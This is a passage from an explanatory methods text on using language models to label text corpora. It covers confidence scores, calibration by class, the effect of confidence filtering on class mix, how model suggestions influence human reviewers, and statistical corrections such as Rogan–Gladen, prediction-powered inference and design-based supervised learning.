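| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Verbalised | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Agreement of four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Verbalised, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

Random numbers have the lowest calibration error in the table, although they are useless for finding labelling errors. A team should therefore check both how well a score ranks the labels and how well it is calibrated.

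Verbalised scores also take very few values. On 872 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), Qwen3-32B used only eight, from 60% to 98%, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were just as concentrated, and letting either model reason first made little difference. This leaves a team few places to put a threshold. Dropping the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold dropped 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

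The weighted version in the table uses the probability of each digit as well as the digit the model wrote:

score = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Suppose a model writes "95" as its confidence. For the first digit it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2, and for the second it gave 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1. The weighted score is 10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + 0.9 × 5 = 92.5. Weighting the digits this way produced at least 630 distinct values per dataset instead of at most 12. With these scores, a team could reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 by dropping 28.1% of the labels. The weighting improved the ranking but, as the table shows, did not change the calibration error. Like the label-prior corrections, it needs access to token probabilities.

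### The prompt changes the score

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or verbalised scores are better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, suggest that this is partly because a token probability depends on the text before the answer. In tests of five open models on four sets of questions, they kept each model's answer, its verbalised score and the answer's grade fixed, and changed only the prompt used to read the token probability.

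When the prompt contained only the question, the token scores had an average AUC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of the verbalised scores. With the prompt that had produced the answer, the token scores' average AUC rose to 0.757. The average token score also rose, from 0.149 to 0.732. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching between the two prompts clearly reversed which score ranked the answers better.

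Labelling is closer to a multiple-choice test, where the model answers with a letter. In that format the AUC shifted by only 0.043 on average and the same score was always better, although the calibration of one of the five models still shifted a lot. Kim and Kang also found that a recalibration fitted under one prompt didn't work under another. A team should therefore read the probabilities and set its thresholds under the exact prompt it will use to label the corpus.

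Token probabilities are also often too high. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B got 15.6% of yes/no questions wrong and had a calibration error of 14.9 points, about what it would have if it were nearly certain of every answer. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern on this task. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards good answers. It pushes probability towards whichever answer earns slightly more reward, whereas training on example answers teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs. When they trained Qwen3-4B further on correct answers from their seven tasks, its average calibration error fell from 16.3 points to 3.4. Further reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable.

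All of these calibration errors are averages over every label, so they can be small when the scores for one class are badly wrong.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for each label

Suppose Annotator A gives a confidence of 81.5% with every label. It is right on 81.5% of the comments, so it is perfectly calibrated. But only 950 of its 2,750 "hateful" labels are right, or 34.5%, compared with 7,200 of its 7,250 "not hateful" labels, or 99.3%. The two errors cancel in the average:

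0.275 × 34.5% + 0.725 × 99.3% = 81.5%

A score that varies can hide the same problem. Suppose A uses three values instead of one, with these results:

| Stated confidence | All labels | "Hateful" labels | "Not hateful" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,800 of 4,000 right (95%) | 310 of 500 (62%) | 3,490 of 3,500 (99.7%) |
| 85% | 2,550 of 3,000 right (85%) | 315 of 750 (42%) | 2,235 of 2,250 (99.3%) |
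| 60% | 1,800 of 3,000 right (60%) | 325 of 1,500 (22%) | 1,475 of 1,500 (98.3%) |

The "All labels" column is an ordinary reliability table and shows perfect calibration. The other two columns split it by the label A assigned. A "hateful" label at 95% confidence is wrong more than a third of the time, while a "not hateful" label at 60% is almost always right. Once the team has human labels, the split requires no extra labelling, so there is little reason to report calibration without it.

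To make such a table for a real corpus, the team sorts the model's labels by class and confidence band, has people label a random sample of texts from each cell, and records the share of the model's labels that were right. With 100 texts per cell, this takes 600 human labels. For the "hateful" labels at 95% confidence, the accuracy estimate of 62% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is small enough to show that accuracy is well below 95%.

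The "not hateful" cells are harder to measure. A sample of 100 would contain about one error on average, and often none. Even finding no errors in 300 texts would only show that the error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows about 70 missed comments among 7,250 labels. This matters little for Annotator A, but Annotator B misses 600 comments, 6.4% of its "not hateful" labels.

### Recalibrating each label separately

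The simplest fix is to replace the stated confidence with the share in the table. For "hateful" labels, 95% becomes 62%, 85% becomes 42%, and 60% becomes 22%.

For the last two groups, "not hateful" is now the more probable label. If the team relabels them, A's accuracy rises from 81.5% to 91.2%. But only 310 of the 1,000 hateful comments keep the right label, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 69% and the share of comments labelled hateful falls to 5%. Although the probabilities are correct, choosing the more probable label produces a severe class bias in the opposite direction because most comments are harmless. A team that needs a count of hateful comments should instead add up each comment's probability of being hateful, which here gives exactly 1,000. A moderator who wants to find the hateful comments should use a cut-off well below 50%.

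The corrected values, like precision, depend on the class mix, so the human labels have to come from the corpus the team is studying.

Many recalibration methods use fewer human labels by fitting a formula. The most common one, temperature scaling, divides all the log-odds by the same number. This can make an overconfident model less certain, but log-odds of zero stay at zero, so no label changes, and a "hateful" and a "not hateful" label with the same confidence before the correction also have the same confidence after it. Repairing A's scores needs a second number that shifts them towards one class:

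new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

If *b* is zero, this is temperature scaling. Correcting a class bias from a misplaced cut-off requires a nonzero *b*, which the label-prior corrections estimate without human labels.

The same limit applies to a newer method that needs no separate human sample. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), a small network recalibrates a language model using the labelled examples already in its prompt. The language model predicts each example's label before it reads the true one, so its record on the examples shows how far to trust it. On eight new tasks and four new models, the method cut the average calibration error by 41% to 73%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples, the error fell from 12.2% to 4.5%.

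The network's inputs are the probabilities of the two most likely labels and three measures of how the model did on the previous example. None of them identifies the label the model chose. If A's "hateful" and "not hateful" labels had the same inputs, the network would give them the same corrected confidence. The large drop in average error is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right for each class.

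### Do low scores mark the errors?

A tempting argument says that a team can skip all this:

1. Wrong labels have lower confidence than right ones.
2. This is also true of the errors that cause the class bias.
3. Dropping the labels with low confidence does not distort the mix of classes.
4. So the labels that remain are free of class bias.

Wrong labels tend to have lower confidence, but the tendency is modest. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, ranked the labels of three models on three tasks (stance, ideology and the framing of news on gun violence) from least to most confident. They measured how quickly a person reading down the list would find the errors. On their scale, a random order scores 50, and a perfect order would score between about 79 and 89 because the models were wrong on 23% to 42% of the texts.

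| Score | Average |
|---|---|
| Verbalised percentage | 55.0 |
| Verbalised level, from "no" to "absolute" confidence | 55.6 |
| Probability of the chosen label | 57.9 |
| Gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest labels | 64.2 |
| Sum of these gaps over the models that chose the same label | 66.8 |

In one case, a person who checked the least confident 20% of the labels would have found about half of the errors. That saves work, but it misses the other half, which are among the more confident labels. The models in that study are old, and the newer ones that Xie and colleagues tested did better, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.86 on classification tasks. Neither study shows whether the errors were spread evenly across the classes.

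### Confident errors

Errors that come from a misunderstood category are the least likely to have low confidence. In the five-comment example, the model with the definition error gave its highest score, 0.95, to its wrong label for the insult to a senator, and only 0.65 to its correct label for the calm slur against an ethnic group. Dropping every label below 0.7 would keep the mistake and remove a correct label.

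The Caltech experiment with borrowed definitions, described earlier, shows that a wrong definition can change the labels with little effect on the models' stated confidence. Casanova and colleagues recorded an average confidence of 88.1% with the right definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with a wrong one. With the definition of toxicity from online gaming, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 76.4%, while confidence rose slightly to 88.5%.

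High confidence in wrong labels isn't necessarily a fault in the scores. Casanova and colleagues interpret the scores as certainty about the label given the instructions. A model that applies a clear rule to a clear case should be confident even if the rule is wrong for the task, so the score can't reveal that the rule is wrong. Casanova and colleagues suggest labelling the same texts under several plausible definitions and comparing the results, which would show how much the share of texts assigned to the class depends on the wording.

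Agreement between repeated answers has the same weakness and is more dangerous, because each answer seems to add new evidence. Suppose Annotator A calls a comment hateful. If 10% of comments are hateful, the odds that this one is hateful start at 1 to 9. Each "hateful" answer multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, but only if A's errors are independent from one run to the next.

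| "Hateful" answers in a row | Probability, if errors are independent | Probability, if each run repeats the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 34.5% |

Real models are often close to the last column. The errors in the repeated runs of Qwen3 judges mentioned earlier had correlations of 0.944 or higher.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove in general that if reviewers share a lasting bias and the method treats their judgements as independent, its confidence in a wrong label can grow without limit. They also show that if a reviewer is as likely to approve a wrong label favoured by the shared bias as a correct one, no number of approvals can distinguish the two. The labelling team then needs a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label from someone who hasn't been asked to confirm the existing one,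 or a final decision by an arbiter.

Their system keeps both explanations as possibilities and chooses the next step by its cost and expected value. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it lowered the expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. This small gain depends on knowing how the bias affects each kind of check.

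A model can check labels more accurately if it sees relevant examples first. *Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations* (2026) reports that a model grading its own labels is often "confidently wrong exactly where errors hide". Its method, SAGE, shows the checking model a few examples with similar meaning before it scores each label. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, similar examples raise the scores of correct labels and lower those of wrong ones. It also reports that SAGE improves error detection in text generation, image captions and classification.

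This fits the result of Patel and colleagues, whose models stopped giving almost every log excerpt the same label once the prompt included three similar past cases. Those cases had correct labels, which is probably essential for correcting class bias. If the examples most similar to the senator comment are other insults to politicians, all of which A has labelled "hateful", they would make the wrong label look more plausible. The same examples, labelled by people who applied the codebook, would show the checking model that such insults don't count as hateful.

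### What a single threshold does to the classes

Even when low confidence scores mark errors, dropping low-scoring labels can change the mix of classes. In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026) sorted 1.68 million tweets by US senators into those about a policy problem, those about a solution and "other". They trained BERTweet, a small classifier rather than a chatbot-style model, on 3,467 expert-labelled tweets. It then labelled the remaining tweets, and the researchers added its most confident labels to the training data, lowering the confidence threshold each round. After the first addition, BERTweet's average confidence was 0.94 for "problem" and 0.87 for "other".

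| Category | Expert labels | Machine labels kept, early round | Machine labels kept, later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 39% | 58% | 45% |
| Solution | 21% | 32% | 38% |
| Other | 40% | 10% | 17% |

The class "other" was the largest in the experts' labels. Melnyk and colleagues describe it as a minority class, but the threshold made it one. The experts had labelled random samples of the tweets, so a different mix in the remaining tweets is unlikely to explain the fall from 40% to 10%. A student classifier trained mainly on these labels would have far too few examples of the category.

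The usual fix is to set a separate threshold for each class. Melnyk and colleagues suggest 0.85 for "problem" and 0.75 for "other", or a quota per class, but they report no test of either. They did test a similar method with GPT-4, in which the prompt asked for a percentage for "problem" and one for "solution", and the remainder was the score for "other". They assigned "other" whenever that score exceeded a cut-off tuned on labelled tweets. Accuracy was 60.9% and macro-F1 0.374, worse than the 65.8% and 0.481 they got by asking for the label directly. Separate thresholds can't help much if the scores don't rank the texts well.

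If a team keeps the most confident half of the labels in each class, the filter removes the same share of every class, but it preserves A's bias, and 27.5% of A's remaining labels are still "hateful". If the team requires 90% of the kept labels in each class to be right, it needs the reliability table by label, and no threshold is high enough to reach 90% for A's "hateful" labels.

With the invented scores above, a single threshold does reduce A's overcount, but at a price:

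| Labels kept | Number | Labelled hateful | Truly hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Confidence of 85% or more | 7,000 | 17.9% | 9.3% |
| Confidence of 95% | 4,000 | 12.5% | 8.0% |

Even after the strictest filter, the labels overstate hate by more than half, and the filter removes 68% of the hateful comments. This agrees with Lu and Smith's experiment, in which replacing a labeller's least certain labels recovered only a small part of what its students had lost.

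Sending doubtful labels to people avoids the loss of data. If people correct the 3,000 labels with 60% confidence, they fix 1,200 of A's 1,850 errors. If they check all 2,750 "hateful" labels, whatever their confidence, they fix 1,800. Once a team knows the direction of a class bias, the label can be a better guide to the errors than the confidence score. This works for A because its errors are concentrated in a small group of labels. For B, checking all the "hateful" labels would fix only 180 of 780 errors, because the other 600 are scattered among 9,420 "not hateful" labels. A confidence score is useful for B if it ranks those labels well.

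### When people review the model's labels

These calculations assume that a person who sees a wrong label corrects it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment with 350 crowd workers (410 in a longer version of the paper). The main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and an excerpt could receive several. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

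One group worked without help. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list of "suggested tags", a list marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted. Without help, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With any of the three kinds of suggestion, the majority chose 81% to 87%. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the options were already highlighted. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B also raised the overlap, but by less.

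GPT-4's suggestions also changed how often people used each label. Of the reasons people gave for their own vaccine decisions, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest in the unaided group's labels, with 4 uses. The group that saw GPT-4's list used it 19 times, which tied it for second most common. A researcher using the reviewed labels would have given a different account of why these New Yorkers chose to be vaccinated, even though people had checked every label.

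The reviewed labels also made both models look far better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of the unaided group and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided group, so a second model would have been a poor substitute for independent people.

The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions were wrong. The codebook was subjective, the unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and some may have overlooked labels that GPT-4 caught. Experts who know the codebook well might resist the suggestions better than crowd workers. But Schroeder and colleagues found no sign that workers checked the suggestions carefully and usually rejected them. The workers rated the suggestions as helpful and felt more confident in their own answers. Contrary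 to the preregistered prediction, they weren't faster, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have slowed them down.

Review can therefore leave much of a model's class bias in place. If reviewers check all 2,750 of A's "hateful" labels and accept half of the 1,800 wrong ones, the reported share of hateful items falls only from 27.5% to 18.5%. If the team then uses the reviewed labels to evaluate A, 67% of A's "hateful" labels appear to be correct, when only 34.5% are.

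The safest remedy is to hide the model's label until the reviewer has chosen one. Yang and colleagues' system also lets a platform collect each new judgement without showing reviewers the earlier ones. Blind labelling gives up any help the model's suggestions might have provided, but in this experiment they saved no time. Reviewers also need to see some texts on which the model was confident, because a reviewer who sees only doubtful labels will never find the insult to the senator.

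## Correcting results with a human-labelled sample

If people label 500 of the 10,000 forum comments without seeing the model's answers, the team can use those labels to correct its result for the whole corpus. The team can estimate the model's error rates from the 500 comments and adjust the result to undo their effect. If the 500 were chosen at random, the team can instead add the average error to the result, measured as the human label minus the model label.

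### Reversing the error rates

The prevalence formula used earlier calculates the reported share of a class from its true share. Solving it for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Annotator A, this gives

(0.275 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10

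For Annotator B, it gives 0.038 / 0.38, which is also 0.10. A's labels show almost five times as much hate as B's, but the estimator recovers the true 10% from both.

*AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied the estimator to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, which a language model had sorted by purpose. The correction lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. The result depended on whose labels counted as correct. The corrected educational share was 12.7% with only the first annotator's labels and 24.0% with only the second's. The first annotator had labelled 144 posts "Other/Unclear", compared with 77 in the reference labels.

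A team has to estimate the two error rates, and small errors in those estimates matter. Suppose people check 100 harmless comments and find that A labelled 80 of them correctly. A's true specificity could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. The formula gives a hateful share of 18.7% at 0.88 and an impossible −0.7% at 0.72. At a true share of 10%, each point of error in A's specificity moves the answer by 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 points, while each point of error in its sensitivity moves it by only 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13 points. People who check labels for a rare class should therefore spend most of their time on texts outside that class.

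The estimator also becomes less stable as the denominator shrinks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier work showing that its variance grows with one over the square of the denominator, and that the corrected figure can on average be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

Correction is hardest for very rare classes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, to find pregnancies and harm to a fetus in police reports on car crashes, where about one report in a thousand mentions them. Even if people checked 3,000 reports that mention neither and found no false alarms, the false alarm rate could still be 0.1%, which would produce as many false cases as real ones. The study therefore applied the correction only within a selected group of reports, where the apparent share of cases was about a thousand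 times higher. The corrected count can't include cases outside that group.

### Error rates that do not carry over

The estimator assumes that the error rates measured on the checked texts hold for all the texts being counted. In both the politics and sport sections of the forum, 10% of comments are hateful, but A's specificity is 0.80 for politics and 0.90 for sport. A team using the average, 0.85, for both would estimate that 15.6% of politics comments and 4.4% of sport comments are hateful. The uncorrected labels showed a false gap of 9 percentage points, and the correction widens it to 11 because it divides the gap by 0.80.

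Fiedler found the same problem when a language model graded the answers of two other models. On biology questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, a correction that used one model's error rates for both gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a large enough mismatch between the two models, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw grades were.

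A team can test whether a correction works on new sources by labelling a few texts from each one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a correction to one chatbot's answers and checked whether its average error was zero on the answers of four others. The correction passed for three of them but failed for the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful and whose answers scored 0.31 lower than the correction predicted. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests the procedure but does not show how the scores compare with human judgement.

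Even when the rates carry over, a small sample may not be enough for a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results of two experimental conditions using 48 calibration texts for each. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the direction of the difference was unknown. More calibration texts would narrow the interval but wouldn't prove that the calibration texts resemble those in the main experiment.

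The estimator fails when an annotator gives every text the same label. An annotator that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar failure in an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the reported share is zero, the corrected share can't be above zero, whatever the error rates are. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had never connected its quality scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

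### Adding the average error from a random sample

Design-based correction avoids error rates altogether. The team draws a random sample from the corpus itself, has people label it, and calculates the average difference between the human and the model labels. With 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful":

corrected share = model's share in the corpus + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

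This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues proposed for social science the same year, works on the same principle.

Suppose a random sample of 500 forum comments contains 44 hateful ones, a little below the expected 50. Annotator A flags 42 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the 456 harmless comments. The average difference between the human labels and A's labels is (2 − 80) / 500 = −15.6 points, so the corrected share is 27.5% − 15.6 = 11.9%.

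This method doesn't assume anything about the pattern of the model's errors. They can differ between classes, topics or authors, because the random sample contains each kind of error in about the same proportion as the corpus. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that design-based supervised learning targets the right quantity even when the model's labels are arbitrarily wrong, as long as the researcher knows each text's probability of being sampled. The method still works if the model never flags anything, because the corrected share is then the share that human labellers flagged in the sample.

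The team should not also use the 500 labels to improve the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that doing so makes the model's errors look smaller in the sample than in the rest of the corpus, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. Rewriting the prompt until A agrees with the 500 labels would cause this problem, so the team should tune the prompt on other texts.

### Why class bias wastes the plain correction

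The plain correction is right on average, but for Annotator A it is less precise than using the human labels alone. With 500 human labels, the corrected estimate has a margin of error (the half-width of a 95% confidence interval) of ±3.4 points. The hateful share among those 500 labels, calculated without A's 10,000 labels, has a margin of ±2.6 points.

Class bias produces errors on some comments and not on others, so one human label is not enough to correct A's scores, as it would be if they were all too high by the same amount. A and the human labellers disagree on 18.5% of comments, while only 10% of comments are hateful, so the average disagreement varies more from sample to sample than the share of hateful comments does.

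The solution is to give the model's labels less weight:

corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight for a yes/no label is the amount by which a flag raises the probability that the comment is hateful. Of the comments A flags, 34.5% are hateful, compared with 0.7% of those it doesn't, so the best weight is 0.34. The plain correction gives flags too much weight because it counts each one as a full hateful comment.

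A flagged 122 of the 500 comments in the sample above, or 24.4%, which is 3.1 points below its rate in the corpus. The sample therefore has too few comments of the kind A flags, and probably too few hateful ones.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 44 / 500 | 8.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.100 / 0.779 | 12.8% |
| Plain correction | 8.8 + 1 × 3.1 | 11.9% |
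| Weighted correction | 8.8 + 0.34 × 3.1 | 9.9% |

A different sample would give different figures, and the weighted correction wouldn't always be the closest. The margins show how the methods compare over many samples of 500.

| Method | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.5 | ±4.7 | ±3.3 |
| Plain correction | ±3.4 | ±2.4 | ±2.7 |
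| Weighted correction | ±2.3 | ±2.3 | ±2.1 |
| Best weight | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

A and B are equally useful after weighting, although B is more than ten points more accurate and their biases are opposite. The gain is modest for both. The weighted correction with A's labels and 500 human-labelled comments does as well as about 670 human-labelled comments alone.

These margins agree with a proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, that in large samples the plain correction always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They also proved that for yes/no labels the weighted correction is the most precise method possible without further assumptions. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is still useful when the checked texts have a different class mix from the corpus, as with a balanced reference set, whereas a design-based correction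 needs a sample from the corpus itself.

The weighted correction improves estimates little when the model's labels are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone, but this does not guarantee a reduction. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model's preferences between pairs of answers were only weakly correlated with people's, and the weighted correction improved the estimates marginally.

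### Choosing which texts people label

A team can get a more precise estimate from 500 labels by sampling flagged and unflagged comments separately. Suppose people label 250 comments that A flagged and 250 that it didn't. A flagged comment then has a 9.1% chance of entering the sample (250 of 2,750) and an unflagged one a 3.4% chance (250 of 7,250). The team has to correct for this imbalance, because the plain average of the differences would be about −32 points, giving a hateful share of −5%. If the team instead weights each group by its size in the corpus, the estimate is right on average and the margin of error falls to ±1.8 points. Reaching that margin with a random sample and no model would take about 1,100 human labels.

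With Annotator B, the same split would widen the margin to ±2.9, wider than with human labels alone. Most of B's errors are among the 9,420 comments it didn't flag, and this sample includes only 250 of those. The direction of the class bias therefore determines how to divide the human labels between flagged and unflagged comments.

Design-based supervised learning handles such samples by building a corrected value for every text. If nobody labelled the text, the value is the prediction. If someone did, it is

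prediction + (human label − prediction) / sampling probability

The prediction usually comes from a small statistical model, trained on the human labels to guess the right answer from the language model's label and other facts such as the author or date. Training this model sets the weight automatically. The researcher splits the corpus into parts, often five, and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no text's own human label influences its prediction.

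*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference. The researchers ran regressions on four datasets (product reviews, misinformation, biographies and offensive German tweets) and measured how close each method came to the results from expert labels on every text. On average, both methods came closer than the same number of expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually came closest. But on the misinformation data, design-based supervised learning was worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers ruled out several explanations without finding the cause. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

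A team can also choose comments for human labelling by the model's confidence instead of its labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o labels every text and gives its confidence in each label. As human labels arrive, the researchers train a small model to predict the size of GPT-4o's error from its confidence, and they send people the texts with large predicted errors more often. The final estimate corrects for the texts' unequal chances of selection and includes a weight like the one above.

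Gligorić and colleagues tested it on five quantities with 500 human labels each. The gain in the table is the increase in the effective number of human labels, so +30% means that 500 labels gave the precision of 650. The second column shows how often a 90% confidence interval calculated from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the right value.

| Quantity | GPT-4o alone: interval correct | Plain correction: gain | Confidence-driven: gain |
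|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and perceived politeness | 52% | −17% | +30% |
| Link between "we" words and perceived politeness | 69% | −8% | +319% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement that global warming is serious | 0% | +14% | +103% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 2% | +21% | +30% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 90% | +61% | +64% |

As for Annotator A, the plain correction was sometimes worse than human labels alone. The global warming result is still a good reason to correct, because GPT-4o's labels gave a link in the wrong direction even though it agreed with people most on that task.

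The weight protects against bad model labels but not against a bad choice of texts for people to label. Gligorić and colleagues note that misleading confidence scores can make the estimate worse than one from a simple random sample. Suppose a model is sure that insults to politicians are hateful, so each of those comments has only a 1% chance of being labelled by a person. When a person does label one, the model's error on it counts for 100 comments, so the estimate depends heavily on how many happen to be drawn. Choosing some of the texts purely at random limits this problem.

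### Keeping the probabilities

All the corrections so far would also work with a probability in place of a yes/no label. Wang and Li tested whether probabilities work better, using those that GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave for every category. They ran the same regressions with the probabilities and with only the most likely category, on news sentences, online comments rated for hate speech, and reports of protests. They repeated each analysis 2,000 times with different random samples of human labels.

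Using the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the results were corrected with human labels, but in only five without correction. With correction, the error fell by 3.4% to 20.8% using the plain method and by 0.6% to 4.1% using the learned one, which follows design-based supervised learning. The table gives the typical error of the regression results, in percentage points, for the hate-speech comments (300 human labels) and the protest reports (450).

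| Data and model | Uncorrected labels | Human labels alone | Plain correction, labels | Plain correction, probabilities | Learned correction, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Luna | 4.86 | 5.23 | 5.99 | 5.78 | 4.81 |
| Hate speech, Sonnet 5 | 5.51 | 5.23 | 5.67 | 4.84 | 4.66 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3 | 3.26 | 5.23 | 6.25 | 5.62 | 4.78 |
| Protests, Luna | 3.98 | 5.19 | 5.21 | 4.40 | 4.12 |
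| Protests, Sonnet 5 | 3.47 | 5.19 | 5.34 | 4.38 | 4.09 |
| Protests, Qwen3 | 3.41 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 4.53 | 4.30 |

In all six rows, the plain correction with labels did worse than human labels alone, as the calculation for Annotator A predicts.

Probabilities help because they distinguish between texts that have the same label. In the previous section's invented reliability table, between 22% and 62% of A's "hateful" labels were right, depending on the stated confidence. Using those shares would lower the weighted correction's margin of error by about 5%, so the same precision would need about a tenth fewer human labels. Wang and Li report savings of 6% to 12% on the news sentences and protest reports, and little or nothing for two of the three models on the hate-speech comments. Keeping the probabilities takes almost no effort, so it is worthwhile even for a small saving.

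In four of the six rows, the uncorrected labels have the smallest error. Correction removes the bias but adds the random error of a few hundred human labels, and on these tasks the bias was smaller than that random error. A researcher can't tell which error is larger without human labels. On the news sentences, the plain correction reduced the error of Qwen3's probabilities from 16.8 points to 9.8. The error of uncorrected labels stays the same however many texts the model labels, while the error of a corrected estimate shrinks as people label more.

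### A test of 21 remedies

The largest comparison of corrections seems to contradict these results. Baumann and colleagues, who used 2,361 hypotheses to measure how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions, also tested 21 combinations of methods that use human labels as a remedy. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by low confidence, or with an active method that predicts the model's errors. They then analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels without correction, or applied a correction. When an analysis used model labels, they picked the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or used the model that did best on the human-labelled texts.

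Baumann and colleagues found that the rate of false effects was around 10% with just 100 human labels and no model labels. When they added the model's labels for all the other texts without correction, the rate was 30% to 38%, even with up to 100,000 model labels. The corrections also kept false effects low, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections missed far more real effects than combining human and uncorrected model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave fewer wrong conclusions overall, about 20%, than any method that used a model.

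Much of the contradiction comes from comparing with the uncorrected mixture. Suppose a researcher compares two forums of 5,000 comments each, one with 10% hateful comments and the other with 20%, and splits the human labels evenly between them. The table gives the approximate chance that each method finds a significant difference using Annotator A's labels. The last column is for the politics and sport sections, where the true shares are equal but A's error rates differ.

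| Method | Finds the real gap, 100 human labels | Finds the real gap, 500 human labels | Reports a gap that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Human labels alone | 29% | 89% | 5% |
| Plain correction | 25% | 82% | 5% |
| Weighted correction | 42% | 97% | 5% |

The uncorrected labels find every real gap only because they produce a significant difference whether or not a real gap exists. Replacing them with any valid method that uses 100 human labels raises the rate of missed effects by 58 to 75 percentage points, matching the increase that Baumann and colleagues report and call an inherent trade-off. The correction removes the unwarranted certainty, but 100 human labels are too few to provide good evidence of a real gap.

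The studies also differ in what they measure and which models they use. Gligorić and colleagues, like Wang and Li, measure the precision of estimates, and a 30% gain in precision may not be enough to make a result significant. Gligorić and colleagues also used only GPT-4o for their main results, while Baumann and colleagues included models with as few as 1 billion parameters, whose labels add less information.

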